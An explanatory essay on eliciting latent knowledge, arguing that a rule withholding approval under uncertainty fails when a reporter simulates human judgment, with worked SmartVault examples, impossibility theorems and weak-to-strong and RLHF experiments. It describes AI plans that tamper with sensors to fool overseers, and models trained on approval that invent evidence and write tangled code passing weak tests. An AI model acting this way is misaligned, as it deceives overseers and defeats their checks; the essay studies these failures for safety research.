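# Why withholding approval under uncertainty fails when an AI's reporter simulates human judgment

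## The vault, the prediction model, the reporter and the rule that withholds approval

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI safety problem of training a machine-learning model to report facts that its predictions depend on but its ordinary outputs leave out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on aligning AI systems with human intentions, posed the problem in December 2021. The usual example is a system that predicts what cameras will record if someone carries out a plan. Some plans interfere with the cameras, so the predicted recording looks fine even though the events behind it are disastrous. Whoever chooses a plan needs a way to recognise these cases.

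One common precaution is to ask the model whether the outcome is safe and go ahead only if it answers with a confident yes. This can fail if the model has learned to answer as a person would after watching the recording. A plan that interferes with the cameras thoroughly enough will then get a confident but false yes, and a search for plans that pass the check will tend to find such plans.

### The vault

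*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets the problem in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and moving parts designed to protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI system operates it instead. The AI searches over many possible sequences of actions and executes the one with the best predicted consequences.

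A person can follow some of these sequences. Many others are opaque plans, meaning that a human cannot follow the steps well enough to tell what they do. The owner can still judge an opaque plan by watching the video that the system predicts. An obvious design, then, is to train a model on human judgments of predicted videos and let the system search for plans that score well. But a high-scoring opaque plan may swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, and the video would look the same as if the real diamond were still there.

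Adding sensors helps, but a theft can still fool all of them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) turns the vault into short computer programs in which three measurements serve as the cameras: the greatest shine of any item in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock of equal hardness, and the protector's code has altered the vault so that the other two measurements also indicate a diamond, even though it is gone.

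This is complete tampering, meaning that a human could not distinguish what the sensors show afterward from a normal, safe outcome. Partial tampering leaves signs that a human would find suspicious. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robber who puts up a fake screen that later rips on camera.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supports using many independent sensors, including cameras that watch one another, but not relying on them. A sophisticated enough plan may defeat them, and nobody can be sure in advance how sophisticated it would have to be. The paper also considers it a bad sign to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from one's own security system. Sending a person to look does not solve the problem, because an inspector is one more sensor. In the worst case, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

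### Predictor, reporter and planner

The predictor is the model that takes some early observations, *o*, and a plan, *a*, and predicts what the sensors will show. In ARC's simplified picture, it does this in two stages. It first infers what is going on, which it represents in an internal state, *z*, and then uses *z* to produce a predicted video, *v*.

The reporter reads *z* and answers questions about what is happening in the world, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" ARC attaches it to the predictor as a second output so that it can use what the predictor has already computed. Its answer may be a yes or no, or a probability.

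The planner searches for a plan that the reporter approves or scores highly. It gives a candidate plan to the predictor, the reporter reads the predictor's resulting internal state, and the planner uses the reporter's answer to decide whether to keep the plan or try another. One can imagine the planner trying every plan in turn. A realistic planner would use learned shortcuts, but Christiano and colleagues do not expect these to change the basic picture.

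*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* explains why the setup includes a predictor instead of just one model trained to answer questions. A model that learns only from questions humans can already answer has no data from which to learn the answers to harder ones. But a camera records the effects of events whether or not anyone understands them, so a model that predicts the recording can come to represent things that no human labelled. The reporter's task is then to extract that information.

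### What the predictor represents and the video omits

ARC argues that a model whose only output is a video can still contain the information that the video is false. Its argument uses a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each arrow means that one variable depends directly on another, and each variable has probabilities for its values given the values of the variables that point to it. From the values observed for some variables, one can compute probabilities for the rest.

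Suppose the predictor fixes the early video and the plan, computes a joint probability distribution over everything else (the diamond, the robber, the voltage on some wire), and reads off the later video. If the plan replaces the live camera feed with a recording from last Tuesday, the predictor has to produce Tuesday's shadows instead of tonight's to predict the feed correctly. It can do this reliably only if something in its internal state *z* depends on whether the replacement took place. So *z* contains the fact that someone has tampered with the camera. The video doesn't show this because the tampering worked.

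Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks are not Bayes nets. They use the Bayes net as a test case because a predictor could work that way, so a training method that fails on it is not safe for every possible predictor. They also think a messier predictor is fairly likely to do some of its reasoning in a similar way.

Accurate prediction is stronger evidence that the predictor represents the tampering than that it tracks the diamond. Once the feed is a recording, the pixels no longer depend on where the diamond is, so the predictor can be accurate without tracking it. A capable predictor probably would represent a theft that is part of the plan, but that is a further assumption. An owner who learns that the camera no longer shows the room already has reason to reject the plan, even without knowing how the trick was done.

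### Two reporters

A direct translator is a reporter that answers questions about the world by converting the relevant parts of the predictor's internal state, *z*, into human terms. In ARC's example, the human thinks of the diamond as being in one of a few locations ("inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack", "out of the country"), while the predictor has a separate variable for what occupies each point in space. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and picks the matching human description. When ARC announced the report, it described this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

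A human simulator is a reporter that states what a human would conclude from the predicted sensor readings and the plan. It too has access to *z*, but it extracts only *o*, *a* and *v*. It then imitates human inference to work out what the human would believe had happened after watching the video. Its answer therefore omits anything in *z* that leaves no trace in the plan or the video. The simulated human can read the plan, so an obvious plan to smash the camera would still cause alarm, but a plan the human couldn't understand might not.

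The direct translator computes a function *T*(*z*), and the human simulator computes *H*(*o*, *a*, *v*), where *H* stands for human judgment. The two functions agree when a person could have worked out what happened, which is why training may end up with the wrong one.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* attributes the human simulator's fault to its structure. The reporter works out the answer itself, with roughly human abilities, when it could have looked the answer up in the predictor. The essay warns against reading the simulator as a system that wants to look good to people. It needs no motive to give the wrong answer about the diamond, and it can do so while being sincere, in whatever sense the word applies.

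ARC's problem is to find a training method that produces a reporter that never gives an answer when the model unambiguously "knows" a better one. The quotation marks are ARC's. It doesn't formally define "knows" but lists signs of it, including that the model understands the words in the question, that the question concerns something definite in the world, and that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact and improves its predictions. The method should also require few resources beyond those needed to train the predictor alone. Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to plain questions, such as whether a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake. A solution may wrongly answer questions that are less clear, such as whether it is the same diamond after someone has exchanged its atoms one by one over many years.

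Researchers now also study the problem in language models. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) surveys experiments on models in which researchers had implanted a secret, and on censored models, which withhold real knowledge. The vault is still the clearer case for this argument because it keeps prediction, reporting and planning separate.

### The abstention rule

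If nobody can be sure which reporter training has produced, it is tempting to ask for less. Perhaps the reporter need not be right about every plan, so long as it is unsure when it might be wrong. An abstention rule withholds approval of a plan when a measure of the reporter's uncertainty exceeds a limit. The simplest version uses the reporter's probability that the diamond is safe. Call this *p*(*a*) for plan *a*, and choose a limit *t*, for example 0.95:

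approve *a* only if *p*(*a*) ≥ *t*.

The rule approves a plan when the reporter gives a 0.99 probability that the diamond will stay safe, and withholds approval at 0.60 or 0.02. It therefore treats an uncertain outcome the same as a nearly certain theft.

Safeguards of roughly this form are under active study. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, examine a check that declines an action if its probability of causing harm is too high. They also note a loophole, which is that an agent might steer towards unusual states in which the record shows no harm although harm has occurred. A later design, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compares two predicted futures, one in which the system releases an answer and one in which it keeps silent. If releasing the answer would raise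 the odds of harm by a set amount or more, the system outputs "noprediction". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the reasoning behind such checks most plainly in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025): if the AI is not sure whether an action is harmful, be conservative and do not take it. (Bengio's own proposal tries to train a model that does not imitate human judgment in the first place, so an objection to human simulators reaches it only if that attempt fails.)

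The rule makes sense when the reporter is honest but uncertain. In the plan that swaps the camera feed for an old recording, the predictor might represent the swap but be uncertain where the diamond is. A direct translator would then report something like 0.5, and the rule would block the plan. The rule would also block a plan that relies on machinery the predictor has little data on. The predictor's internal state would spread probability over several outcomes, the translator would report that uncertainty, and the rule would protect the owner without anyone having to understand the plan.

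A simple guarantee supports this intuition. A reporter is calibrated if about 95 in 100 of the plans to which it gives a probability of 0.95 turn out safe, and likewise for every other probability. If the reporter is calibrated and the limit *t* is 0.95, for example, no more than about one in twenty approved plans should go wrong, and a higher limit makes that share smaller. The guarantee holds only for the range of plans on which the reporter is calibrated.

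ARC's view of what people need from a reporter also seems to support withholding approval under uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues write that once it is ambiguous whether humans are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong. On that view, an owner loses little by treating every ambiguous case as a bad one.

Even when the rule works, it rejects good plans that are strange, and it assumes that refusing is safe. Bengio and colleagues state this assumption in their 2026 framework, which takes inaction as the default. If a robber were already at the vault door, doing nothing could lose the diamond, so the system would need some trusted fallback.

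### The argument in four steps

This description assumes that the reporter's doubt is doubt about the diamond. In a human simulator, the reporter's confidence measures how sure a human would be after seeing the video. The argument against the rule starts from that difference. Its account of training and its link to the search come from Christiano and colleagues, and the two steps in between apply their human simulator to a confidence threshold.

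1. Training rewards the reporter for matching the answers that humans gave in situations they understood. A human simulator matches those answers at least as well as a direct translator does, so training may produce a human simulator.

2. When an opaque plan leads to complete tampering, neither the plan nor the predicted video contains anything that would make a human doubt that the diamond is safe. The human simulator therefore gives "safe" a high probability, even though the predictor's internal state represents the tampering.

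3. The abstention rule looks only at that probability. Since it is above the limit, the rule approves the plan. The result is a confident error, a wrong answer given with enough confidence to pass the abstention rule.

4. The planner searches a very large number of plans for one that passes. Plans that protect the diamond pass, and so do plans that tamper completely, and nothing in the reporter's answers separates them. Where complete tampering is easier to achieve than real protection, the search will tend to return it.

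## Why training on human answers can produce a reporter that simulates the human

Training a reporter requires correct answers, which people can supply only for plans whose outcomes they understand. Christiano and colleagues therefore begin with cases where a weak AI runs the vault. A person reads each plan, watches the video and answers questions about what happened. The weak AI sometimes tampers with the sensors, but so clumsily that the person always notices. The hope is that a reporter trained on these easy cases will still answer correctly when a stronger AI proposes plans that nobody can understand.

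Call the human's answer in case *i* the label *y*ᵢ, and let the training loss be the share of cases in which the reporter's answer differs from the label. If the human never makes a mistake, then

*T*(*z*ᵢ) = *H*(*o*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every *i*,

and the direct translator and the human simulator both have a loss of zero. A larger dataset of the same kind doesn't help, because the two reporters agree on the new cases as well. Which one emerges then depends on the inductive bias of the training method, meaning its tendency to settle on some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others. Christiano and colleagues do not predict the outcome. They reject this way of training because the simulator is a possible result and they want a method that works even in the worst case.

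The simulator is also a natural solution, because the labels came from a person watching videos. A model of that person is in one sense exactly the right model of the labels.

### Mistakes in the labels

Mistakes in the labels break the tie. Suppose the video misled the human in *k* of *N* cases. The simulator reproduces those mistakes and still has a loss of zero, while the translator gives the true answers and has a loss of *k*/*N*.

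*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives an everyday example. People want a language model to stop answering that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, so they rate a long list of its answers right or wrong. If they misjudge even one answer, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits all the ratings, but the rule "give the answer the questioner believes" still does.

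Only some mistakes have this effect. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) distinguish noisy mistakes from learnable ones. A model can learn the pattern when a labeller overlooks the same kind of fake diamond every time, but occasionally pressing the wrong key leaves no pattern to learn, so it favours neither reporter.

How many learnable mistakes are too many depends on what else the training method rewards. Suppose it adds a penalty *P* for some feature of the reporter, such as its complexity, and picks the reporter with the lowest total. It then picks the translator over the simulator only if

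*k*/*N* < *P*(*H*) − *P*(*T*).

The translator's advantage on the penalty determines how high an error rate training can tolerate. If the translator has no advantage, training can't tolerate any errors. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if 10,000 labels are enough to train the translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 does no harm, but a dataset of a billion labels might need an error rate of about one in a billion.

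They nevertheless treat bad labels as the more manageable half of the problem. Trainers could penalise only the answers that a human is confident are wrong, have an AI critic point out what the human may have missed, or recheck the few labels that most affect the reporter's behaviour. But even when every label is right, an honest reporter and one that simulates the human can fit the labels equally well, and none of these methods favours the honest one.

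### Better data, better simulators

An obvious way to break that tie is to find cases where an observer would be fooled but someone else knows the truth. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to get labels for such cases, and for each they describe a reporter that fits the new labels without being a direct translator.

One way to distinguish a reporter that simulates the human from the translator is to let a trusted person operate the vault, try to deceive other people, and then label the result. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and believes the video. The operator labels the diamond as gone, so a reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong and the translator gets it right.

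But a better simulator also gets it right, by simulating an observer who patiently checks all hundred flaws using only concepts that humans already have. It only has to catch the tricks that the predictor catches, because the translator misses the others too. This reporter fails later, when a more capable AI exploits some fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the physics.

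In the next proposal, AI assistants do science and explain their findings to human operators, who can then produce and label harder deceptions. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work well. Even then, gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of a network's parameters to reduce its loss, may give the predictor some knowledge with less computation than it would take to explain that knowledge to people. For example, training a future successor to the protein-folding system AlphaFold might take far less computation than training a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. Anyone with a fixed computing budget may therefore end up with a predictor that has learned things the assisted humans have not. The simulator that fits these labels is a model of the best-informed human that the budget can produce, so it fails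 to report anything that human would miss.

The last proposal removes the gap by having humans adopt the best model of the world that the budget can find. This method, called imitative generalisation, is still speculative. It searches over possible changes to how people picture the world and keeps the one that lets them predict most accurately. But the resulting picture may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People who reason with it could predict the video very accurately and still be unable to say whether the diamond is in the room. They would again need a reporter to match the model's variables to familiar things, and a naive search for one could again return a human simulator.

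Each of these proposals shrinks the set of plans that can fool the reporter, since tampering has to exploit something that a more thorough or better-informed human would also miss. They would give considerable protection against a planner of modest ability. But they don't supply a training case in which the translator scores better than every possible simulator.

Trainers can also penalise features of the reporter itself, but neither of the obvious penalties reliably selects the translator over the simulator. A penalty on complexity favours the translator if specifying where the predictor represents the diamond takes less than specifying a whole human. But the translation gets longer as the predictor's model of the world grows, and it may end up longer than the description of the human, which has a fixed length. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells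 that live or die by simple rules, and imaginary humans who see only cell counts and think in terms of objects. The translator has to store every cell in each object's pattern, so as the objects get larger, it grows faster than the rules the humans use for how objects behave. A penalty on computation time looks more promising, because the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, while a thorough simulator must do its own. If the training cases require only easy inference, however, the simulator also needs little computation. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether some clever dataset would give the translator a lasting advantage in speed.

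### The impossibility theorems

Friedl and colleagues turn the equal-loss argument into theorems. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets where some variables are decisions and others are the rewards, called utilities, that the decisions should maximise. The arrows into a decision show what the decision-maker observes.

In the vault, let *Y* be whether the diamond is safe, *D* the reporter's answer and *E* the judgment of whoever evaluates that answer. The evaluator can't observe *Y* directly, so the reward can't depend on it directly either. The reporter gets 1 if *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise. Moving to new circumstances, such as from a weak AI's plans to a strong planner's, changes the probabilities of some of the variables. Friedl and colleagues call each set of circumstances a distribution.

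They define an honest answer as the agent's own best guess. If *A* stands for the agent's model of the world and **pa** for everything it observes, then the answer *y* is honest when, for every alternative *ŷ*,

Pr*ᴬ*(*Y* = *y* | **pa**) ≥ Pr*ᴬ*(*Y* = *ŷ* | **pa**).

An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong. A football referee who relies on a linesman who is right 99% of the time makes an honest call even when the linesman is wrong. Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest answers and correct answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations are enough to settle the question. Their evaluation simulator is an agent that answers with the evaluator's best guess instead of its own. It generalises the human simulator, since the evaluator could also be a program.

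Under Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A robustly capable agent earns the highest possible expected reward on every training distribution. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the most probable value of *E* differs from the most probable value of *Y* somewhere in training. The proof is that agreement with the evaluator earns the reward, so an agent that maximises reward gives the evaluator's answer even where it believes something else.

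The theorem holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility, provided that the best policy changes with circumstances and that the agent's answer does not affect the reward by changing the world. A reporter that learns from recordings of past plans meets the last condition, but it may not if its answers decide which plan goes ahead. The strongest assumption is perfect optimality, which no real training run achieves, and experiments suggest that this shortfall matters a lot.

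Theorem 5.2 covers the case of perfect training labels. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but does on some other distribution, and the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in training. The strategy may then output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares an objective that rewards true answers with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. On every training distribution, the same policies are optimal for both. The objectives differ on the distribution where the evaluator errs, but training does not include that distribution.

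Despite the paper's title, Theorem 5.2 shows only that training *may* yield the simulator. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could return either. The theorem gives no probability for the bad outcome, and it would hold even if gradient descent produced honest reporters nearly every time, as long as nobody could establish this in advance. It does not cover strategies with a known bias towards honest agents, or methods that read the predictor's internals instead of judging behaviour alone. Friedl and colleagues still apply it to systems with no goals of their own, such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, and they prove it even under the generous assumption that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables.

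### Answers given as probabilities

The abstention rule needs a probability, but the theorems cover only agents that assert a single value. Friedl and colleagues explicitly leave aside agents that report probabilities, such as 0.6 for sunshine, 0.2 for rain and 0.2 for fog. They note in their appendix that such agents would need another definition of honesty.

By the obvious definition, an honest reporter states its own probability that the diamond is safe, Pr*ᴬ*(*Y* = safe | **pa**). To encourage this, trainers could use a strictly proper scoring rule, a reward whose expected value is highest only when a forecaster states its actual probabilities. One example is −(*p* − *e*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *e* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. In the vault, the trainers don't know whether the diamond is safe, so they have to set *e* from the human's judgment. The report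 that maximises the expected reward is then the probability that the human will say the diamond is safe.

The equal-loss argument now requires a cleaner training set, in which the probabilities of *E* and *Y* match in every case, not just the best guesses. Random slips now matter too, because if labellers flip 5% of their answers at random, the best report for a diamond that is certainly safe is 0.95. Yes-or-no labels can also inflate confidence. A human who is 80% sure the diamond is safe and always gives the likelier answer will say "safe" every time, so a reporter that predicts the answer would report close to 1.

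Outside training, the two probabilities would also have to fall on opposite sides of the rule's limit, for instance 0.02 for the honest reporter and 0.99 for the simulator. The lemma behind Theorem 5.2 applies to any two objectives that agree in training and diverge badly elsewhere, so such an extension looks feasible, but Friedl and colleagues do not prove one. In Christiano and colleagues' Game of Life example, both reporters answer in probabilities. The honest reporter adds up the probability that the predictor gives to histories in which the object's pattern appears, and the simulator reports what a human would infer from the cell counts.

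### What trained models copy from their teachers

None of this shows what training does in practice. The best-known experiment on the question replaces the human with a weak model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on correct answers, used those models to label new examples, and trained larger "student" models on the labels. They then measured how far each student closed the performance gap between its weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would not close the gap at all.

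The students did better than that. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher typically closed about half of the gap. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually closed only about a tenth. On chess puzzles, they closed almost none of it with the smallest teachers, but over 40% when teacher and student were close in size.

The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which is possible only if they reproduced some of the errors. When a student was much larger than its teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as it began to fit the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have closed another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires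 the correct answers, which a supervisor of a superhuman system would lack.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them, which counts against the worry about simulators. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, also reduced the copying. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this reward raised the median share of the gap closed on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

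Burns and colleagues give a reason for caution about applying this to people. A strong model has probably learned little about how a small model goes wrong, but it has likely learned a great deal about how humans think, so it may imitate a human teacher much more easily. They call this problem imitation saliency, and it is directly relevant to the vault.

Later work has mostly asked why students improve on their teachers at all. As EleutherAI, a research group that reproduced the experiments, points out, the effect depends on the student *not* being too good at predicting its labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) builds on a bound from earlier research:

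student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − *ε*),

where the misfit measures how far the student departs from the teacher's labels and *ε* is a remainder. The guaranteed gain comes entirely from disagreement with the labels, so a student with no misfit has no guaranteed gain. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the existing explanations for why students stop short of imitation. They have more capacity than the teacher, face different constraints in training, or stop before they have absorbed the teacher's errors. Two of these three are limits on how well the student fits its labels, and more thorough training could remove them. That is where Theorem 5.1's perfect optimiser sits.

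The kind of error also matters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested 12 pairs of weak and strong models on 15 tasks to see whether students gain because the two models know different things. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) continues that line of work and shows mathematically that a teacher's accuracy can be a poor guide to its usefulness, which depends on the part of its error that passes to the student. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines labels with a systematic bias, which are closer to learnable human mistakes than random noise is, and proposes retraining the student on the examples about which it is most confident. That remedy would suit a human simulator poorly, because the simulator may be most confident where the tampering is complete.

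### Human feedback and convincing mistakes

An experiment with human judges gave a less encouraging result. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that rewards a model for outputs people are likely to approve. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. A model of human judgments, either of similar answers or of chatbot replies in general, supplied the reward for answers. Programs were rewarded for passing two very simple tests, which resembled the checks the human judges wrote. Judges then had three minutes to assess an answer or ten minutes to assess a program.

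Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points. Correctness barely moved.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
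| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The judges worked no less hard after the training, spending slightly longer on the programs and writing slightly more tests. The models had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers, to invent more persuasive evidence, and to write tangled programs that were hard to read but passed the few tests a person would think to run. On the questions, judges were more often fully confident that wrong answers were right, although Wen and colleagues advise caution here because the payment scheme discouraged people from admitting they were unsure. When the researchers rewarded the model for true correctness instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often.

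That last comparison links the effect to the flawed reward. But these models had no separate predictor for a reporter to read. They wrote the answers the judges saw, so the experiment shows that training on approval can teach a model what convinces people, but not that a reporter with access to the truth in *z* would ignore it. The models were also small even for 2024.

### Telling the model who is judging

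If labels reflect the evaluator's limits, one response is to tell the model what those limits are. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, they give the model a description of a better evaluator than any in the data and test whether it behaves accordingly. They present the method partly as a response to the human simulator.

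Their experiment on political even-handedness used 3,240 new pairs of prompts and only slanted answers, in four styles from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with the correct description of each answer's slant, with shuffled descriptions, or with none. At test time the description read "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training. On 1,350 unseen pairs, the model trained with correct descriptions scored 64.8% for even-handedness, against 49.4% with shuffled descriptions and 49.8% with none. The original model scored 82.0% before any slanted training, so the method undid only part of the damage from the slanted data. Harris and colleagues treat the scores as evidence only of the effect's direction, because one Claude model wrote the training answers and a related one graded the results.

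A test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, is closer to the reporter's problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for rejecting it and *s* for accepting it. The value of *s* represented how suggestible the evaluator was and ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. If the values are spread evenly, *s* averages 1, so a model that doesn't know *s* earns the same on average whether it rejects or accepts a wrong answer, which is close to the equal-loss situation.

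When *s* was stated correctly in training and set to zero at test time, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% with no description and 47.6% with shuffled descriptions. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% with no description and 48.4% with shuffled ones. Across nine training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the share of wrong answers accepted had a standard deviation of 15.8 percentage points. The model learned to use the description in six runs, and in the other three it stayed as sycophantic as the original model, which accepted 47.4% of wrong answers.

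The model learned what a strict evaluator wants from training cases where *s* was below 1, because those cases rewarded truth over agreement. The vault has no such cases for complete tampering, because no evaluator in the data can detect it. A reporter asked to answer for "an evaluator who sees everything" might consult the predictor's internal state or simulate a very well-informed human. Labels from the available evaluators would fit either behavior.

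### Why honest answers might generalise anyway

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that simple training would work. The most natural way for the reporter to answer a question about the situation may be to translate what the predictor has already computed, instead of reasoning from the video from scratch.

Burns and colleagues make a similar case for language models. A model that can write complicated code should already have some knowledge of whether the code does what the user asked. Human labels would then only have to draw out that knowledge, which is much easier than teaching it, and imperfect labels may be good enough. Harris and colleagues connect this with evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. If "is the diamond there?" is a simple function of *z* and "would this person be fooled?" is a complicated one, training could produce honest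 answers despite a few bad labels. The finding that larger students copy fewer errors fits this view.

The weak point is the assumption that the reporter can easily reuse only the truth. A capable predictor whose world includes people will also have computed a good deal about what they notice and believe, and a reporter could reuse that as easily as the diamond's location. Christiano and colleagues think such sharing is almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter train together. The experiments with weak teachers mostly don't test this problem, because their students were unlikely to have learned how a small model errs. A harder test would give the student many examples of its teacher's judgments, including mistakes, before the labelled training began.

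## Why complete tampering leaves the reporter confident

The theorems and experiments don't establish which reporter a given training run will produce. Even if it produces a human simulator, the abstention rule would protect the diamond if that reporter had low confidence about every plan that defeats the sensors. Whether it does depends on what its confidence measures.

### Two posteriors

A posterior is the probability that someone gives to a claim after taking the evidence into account. Let Pr*ᴾ* stand for the predictor's probabilities and Pr*ᴴ* for the human's. For a given plan, the two reporters state different posteriors:

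direct translator: Pr*ᴾ*(safe | *z*)

human simulator: Pr*ᴴ*(safe | *o*, *a*, *v*)

Christiano and colleagues distinguish a translator, which reports what the human should believe, from a simulator, which reports what the human would believe after seeing the video and the plan.

The predictor may be unsure which video will result. The simulator then works out the human's posterior for each possible video and averages them, using the predictor's probability for each video as its weight:

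simulator's confidence = Σ*ᵥ* Pr*ᴾ*(*v* | *z*) × Pr*ᴴ*(safe | *o*, *a*, *v*).

The pseudocode that Christiano and colleagues give for their Game of Life example computes this average. So the predictor's knowledge does reach the simulator's answer, but only as a forecast of what the camera will show. The translator's probability breaks down in the same way:

translator's confidence = Σ*ᵥ* Pr*ᴾ*(*v* | *z*) × Pr*ᴾ*(safe | *z*, *v*).

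Both lines weight the videos identically, so the reporters differ only in what they conclude from each video. If the human always drew the same conclusion as the predictor, the reporters would agree. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, reach a matching result for AI systems trained on feedback from people who see only part of what happens. If the person knew exactly how the system chose its actions and reasoned perfectly about the environment, the system's apparent performance would equal its true performance. They call this case unrealistic, and it cannot occur in the vault when the plan is opaque.

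Christiano and colleagues describe a case where the two reporters give different answers. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault's AI system prevents it, and some plans access the same memory location repeatedly. The predictor represents that this can corrupt nearby memory and then the camera. For such a plan, it assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to stopping the robber, so the diamond has a 50% chance of appearing safe. The human notices the memory access but doesn't think it matters, and assigns about 1% each to tampering and a successful defence. If the diamond appears safe, the human therefore considers the two explanations equally likely. The simulator multiplies the predictor's 50% by the human's 50% and reports a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, while the translator reports 1%.

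The simulator's answer is far too high, but it would fall short of a 95% threshold. This human expects the robber to win, so they are suspicious when the diamond still seems to be there. They would find a clean video reassuring in a vault where most plans work.

### A clean video and a flicker

In this example, a human cannot follow a plan but knows how such plans usually turn out. Before watching the video, the human thinks there is a 90% chance that the diamond will be safe, a 9% chance that someone will steal it in full view, and a 1% chance that someone will steal it and tamper with the camera. The video then shows the diamond either undisturbed throughout (a clean video) or with a brief flicker. The table gives the probability the human assigns to each video under each explanation (the likelihood) and the resulting posterior. All the numbers are illustrative.

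| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of clean video | Posterior after clean video | Likelihood of flicker | Posterior after flicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.90 | 0.95 | 99.8% | 0.02 | 69.0% |
| Openly stolen | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.3% |
| Stolen with tampering | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.2% | 0.80 | 30.7% |

Each posterior is the prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of all such products. For the clean video, the products are 0.855, 0.00009 and 0.002, which add up to 0.85709, so the first posterior is about 99.8%. With a limit of 95%, the rule approves the plan that leads to the clean video and withholds approval from the one that leads to the flicker.

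Suppose both plans tamper with the camera, and the predictor puts the chance of theft at 99% for each. A direct translator would report a 1% chance of safety for each, so the rule would block both. The simulator reports 99.8% for the plan that tampers thoroughly and 69% for the clumsy one, so the rule approves the first and blocks the second.

Complete tampering also makes the human more confident than they were before watching the video. They first gave the diamond a 90% chance of being safe, which is below the limit, so the rule would have withheld approval without the video. The false video raises that chance to 99.8%, because the human treats a clean picture as evidence that nothing went wrong.

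Realising that tampering can be perfect would not make the human much less confident. If the human thought that tampering *always* produced a clean video, the likelihood in the bottom row would rise from 0.20 to 1, but the posterior for "safe" would fall only to 98.8%. The posterior stays high because the prior for tampering is low, so a human who expected tampering more often would be less sure.

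The rule can also approve a plan that might leave a trace. Suppose the predictor assigns a high probability to the clean video and a small one to the flicker. The simulator averages 99.8% for the clean video and 69% for the flicker, weighted by those probabilities. The result stays above 95% until the chance of a flicker reaches about 15%, so the rule can approve a theft that has a one-in-ten chance of looking suspicious.

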